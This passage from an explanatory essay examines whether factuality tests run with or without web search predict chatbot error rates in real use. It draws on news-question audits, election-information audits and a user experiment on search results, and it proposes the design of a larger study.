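The researchers then repeated the English questions with search off. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%, when guessing would have scored 20%. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most. Its average number of wrong answers to the 25 daily questions rose from 0.8 to 12.2, which moved it from at or near the top of the ranking to at or near the bottom. Someone who used the results without search to choose a chatbot for news would have passed over one of the most accurate.

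Two other changes kept search on and left the ranking almost intact. On one day in April, the researchers asked questions both with and without the answer options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% without them, so the error rate more than doubled, but the models stayed in the same order. (The graders were three other language models, which agreed unanimously on about 95% of the answers.)

The other change was to put a false detail in the question. For example, an article about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe described the nine people who died, but the question asked who was in the group of six survivors. One option matched the description of the dead. A model could answer correctly by rejecting the false detail or by finding the true facts despite it.

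| Model | Accuracy on ordinary news questions | Accuracy with a false detail | False details noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |

The order is the same in the first two columns, although the ordinary questions covered all six languages and the altered ones were only in English. But GPT-5 fell from 85% to 19% when the user made a small mistake, a drop no one could have guessed from the first score. The test resembled real use in its topics, timing and tools, but was a very poor guide to the error rate on questions from people who misremember the news.

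How much this matters depends on how often people make such mistakes, which the study didn't measure. If one question in ten contained a mistake, GPT-5's error rate would rise from 15% to roughly 22%, and Grok 4's from 5% to 7.5%. Ordinary mistakes might cause fewer errors than the study's false details, which the researchers designed to mislead.

In this study, scores with search predicted which models would do better under harder conditions, but not how often they would be wrong. The ranking is enough for someone choosing between chatbots, but a hospital needs the error rate to decide whether any of them is accurate enough for its patients. The evidence for the ranking is also thin, since it comes from at most six models and one kind of question.

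Accuracy also depended on the language. Every model did worst in Hindi, where accuracy averaged 79%, compared with between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. In one case, the BBC's Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English sources gave 10–12%. Models that relied on the English sources chose the wrong answer. A test in English would underestimate how often a Hindi speaker gets a wrong answer, even if it copied the product in every other respect. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers sent all the questions from servers in the United States, and search engines adjust results to the user's location.

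Suzgun and colleagues say they study the systems that hundreds of millions of people use, but they sent their questions through the companies' developer interfaces, not the chatbots' websites or apps. The websites and apps can have different instructions, safeguards and search settings, so even this test relies on the untested assumption that its results carry over to them.

### What journalists and election researchers found

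The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists judge whole answers instead. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news that a member of the public might ask, such as what the Ukraine minerals deal was. The journalists reviewed more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025.

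According to the Sofia Globe's *Study*, a news report on the results, the journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. The 20% figure is the closest to an error rate in a factuality test. The 45% figure includes faults that such a test doesn't usually count, so a true answer with a misleading citation could contribute to it.

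In a BBC study from February 2025, more than half of the answers had significant issues, according to the German broadcaster DW. The broadcasters' later study had somewhat better results.

Gemini did worst in the EBU study, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sources. About eight months later, two Gemini models were among the three most accurate on the BBC questions. Google's models had changed in the meantime, but the studies also measured different things. Suzgun and colleagues marked only whether the model chose the right option, so a correct answer with a bad citation would have counted as correct. A test could therefore have predicted the ranking in one study well but not in the other.

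In the autumn of 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), putting questions from voters to seven chatbots. McQue (2026) covered the test for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results. In October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

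Averages hid large differences between products. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. IFPG concluded that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had checked answers from that interface against answers from the web version and found them comparable. Meta made a similar complaint about an election study in 2024, arguing that its public product would have given more accurate answers than the developer interface did, according to Voice of America.

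These arguments are about whether test results apply to real use, and the company's point is reasonable in both cases. A missing safeguard or a different search setting could easily change the answer to a question about a registration deadline. IFPG's comparison is the right kind of response, but it was internal, so outsiders can't check how many questions it covered or how close the results were. Publishing a few hundred paired answers would have been stronger evidence than either side's assurances.

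Claude's result also doesn't match closed-book rankings well. In the same month, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test. The voting researchers may have used another Claude model, so this doesn't prove that the test is misleading. But it is a reason not to assume that the company with the most knowledgeable model will have the most reliable product.

Small changes in what counts as a failure also change the error rate a lot. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer may contain no false statement, so we can't tell from that figure and the 13.9% whether chatbots improved between the two reports.

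The task also matters. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for more than 3,000 guides to the races at particular addresses. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that wasn't taking place. Many mistakes came from websites that seemed to have used AI to produce incorrect information. A chatbot might reliably give the date of an election and still get a full list of candidates wrong, because the list contains many more facts and depends on local sources.

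### Whether search results help people notice mistakes

Kane's fourth step, from an error rate to a decision, depends partly on what users do with wrong answers. A mistake does less harm if the user notices it. Products with search usually show links or extracts, which might help users notice mistakes.

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 560 Americans. Each person saw nine questions with answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1. Three answers were true, three contained a minor falsehood and three a major one. Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

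The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group saw only the questions and answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and the third ran a Google search themselves. The average ratings were:

| Answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor falsehood | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major falsehood | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

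Search results made people more sceptical of false answers, whether the researchers supplied the results or the participants found them. Without search results, people rated true answers only 0.32 points higher than answers with minor falsehoods. The difference was 0.62 points with supplied results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Only people who did their own search rated true answers higher than people without search results did.

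But the effect was modest. Even when shown search results, people rated minor falsehoods about 3.4 on average, on the accurate side of the scale's midpoint. An evaluator can't assume that users will catch a model's small mistakes just because the product displays its sources.

The search results were also unusually helpful. About 91% of them contained a correct answer, and they were independent of the model's mistakes, because the researchers had asked the models to make up the falsehoods. In a product, the model often gets its mistake from the page it cites. If a chatbot takes a nonexistent Senate race from a website, a voter who checks that website will find the race there too. The experiment therefore suggests that links can help with mistakes from a model's memory, but it provides little evidence about mistakes that come from searching.

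People who saw search results also gave the AI system a lower overall rating, averaging about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 in the group without results. A developer who makes mistakes easier to spot may get lower ratings from users.

### The study that would answer the question

The audits and the user experiment provide only indirect evidence about which test condition predicts errors in real use. Suzgun and colleagues tested the same models with and without search, but not on people's own conversations. The other audits measured products but did not also run factuality tests on them with and without search.

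OpenAI's figures for prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations are closer to real use. Across the four models in the GPT-5 system card, the rate of wrong answers on closed-book SimpleQA has a rank correlation of 0.8 with the rate of wrong claims on those prompts, but only 0.4 with the share of responses that contain a major error. Four models from one company are too few to show which correlation is typical.

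A better study would test at least 40 models from several companies, including weak ones. If the models were about equally good, chance would determine most of the differences between them, and even an excellent test would appear to predict little. Each model would answer the same questions under three conditions: closed-book, with a forced search, and with its product's default settings. Under the default settings, the evaluators would also record how often each model searched on the questions it had failed closed-book.

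The number of models matters because correlations from small groups are imprecise. Suppose accuracy in use correlated at 0.5 with closed-book scores and at 0.8 with default-setting scores. With 15 models, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0 to 0.81 and 0.49 to 0.93, which overlap widely. With 40 models, they would be 0.22 to 0.70 and 0.65 to 0.89, which would be much stronger evidence that default-setting scores are the better predictor.

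The evaluators would then need an error rate from real use. They could take a random sample of conversations, with the users' permission, and have specialists check the answers without knowing which model had written them. A sample of conversations that users had flagged would be too biased. The conversations would also have to be too recent for developers to have trained their models on them.

People ask different products different things, which makes their error rates hard to compare. If one chatbot gets mostly requests for recipes and another mostly questions about tax law, the second will probably have the higher error rate even if it is more reliable. The evaluators could make the comparison fair by sending the same sample of opening questions to every product, but this would leave out follow-up questions, which depend on the first answer. They would therefore need to report both the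 error rate on the shared questions and the rate in each product's own conversations.

Checking the answers would be the main expense. If a product gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, the margin of error on that rate is about 1.9 percentage points with 500 checked responses and about 1 point with 2,000. Checking 2,000 responses from each of 40 models, at ten minutes per response, would take specialists more than 13,000 hours. An automated grader could check most of the responses if people reviewed a random sample of its grades, including answers it had marked as true.

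Finally, the evaluators would use the results for some models to predict the error rates of others. The most useful trial would be on models released after the study began, because people consult test scores mainly to learn about new models, and a formula that fits past models might fail when a company changes how it trains models to search.

Such a study could find that a combination of measures predicts errors best, such as the default-setting score together with how often the model searches when it doesn't know the answer. It might also find that the type of question matters more than the tools, in which case evaluators would gain more from improving their prompts than from debating whether to allow search.

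### Likely predictors in three settings

For a chat product that can search, the best available predictor of errors is probably a test with the product's default settings and prompts like those its users write. Suzgun and colleagues' results support ranking such products by their scores with search, and so does HalluHard, where search reversed the order of two models. A closed-book test can still help explain the mistakes a model makes when it doesn't search. On Kale's questions about recent changes, those made up between about a quarter and two-fifths of all mistakes, a share too small and too variable for the closed-book score to predict the overall error rate.

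The closed-book condition is clearly the right one for software without search, but existing closed-book questions may not suit it. A program that writes product descriptions, for example, rarely needs an obscure painter's birth date. SimpleQA might rank models correctly for a general quiz app but be almost useless for choosing a model to write product descriptions. A closed-book test on a few hundred of the developer's own prompts would probably predict errors better than a much larger public test.

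Many programs without search give the model documents to work from, such as a company's returns policy. Their errors depend more on how well the model reads those documents than on what it remembers. A test like the Grounding part of Google's FACTS suite should predict those errors better than a closed-book test or one with web search.

The right test for blocked search depends on how the block works. If a law firm removes the search tool, the closed-book condition matches real use. If the model still has the tool but the firm's network rejects its requests, broken-tool tests are a better match.

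Search can also be partly blocked, and none of these tests measures how models perform when it is. Many websites, including the BBC's, restrict automated access. In the study of BBC questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, perhaps for that reason, but it still answered 90.4% correctly from other sources. It might do much worse on a story that only one newspaper has covered. An evaluator could find out by blocking the best source for each question and checking whether the model finds another, reports that it found none, or gives a wrong answer.
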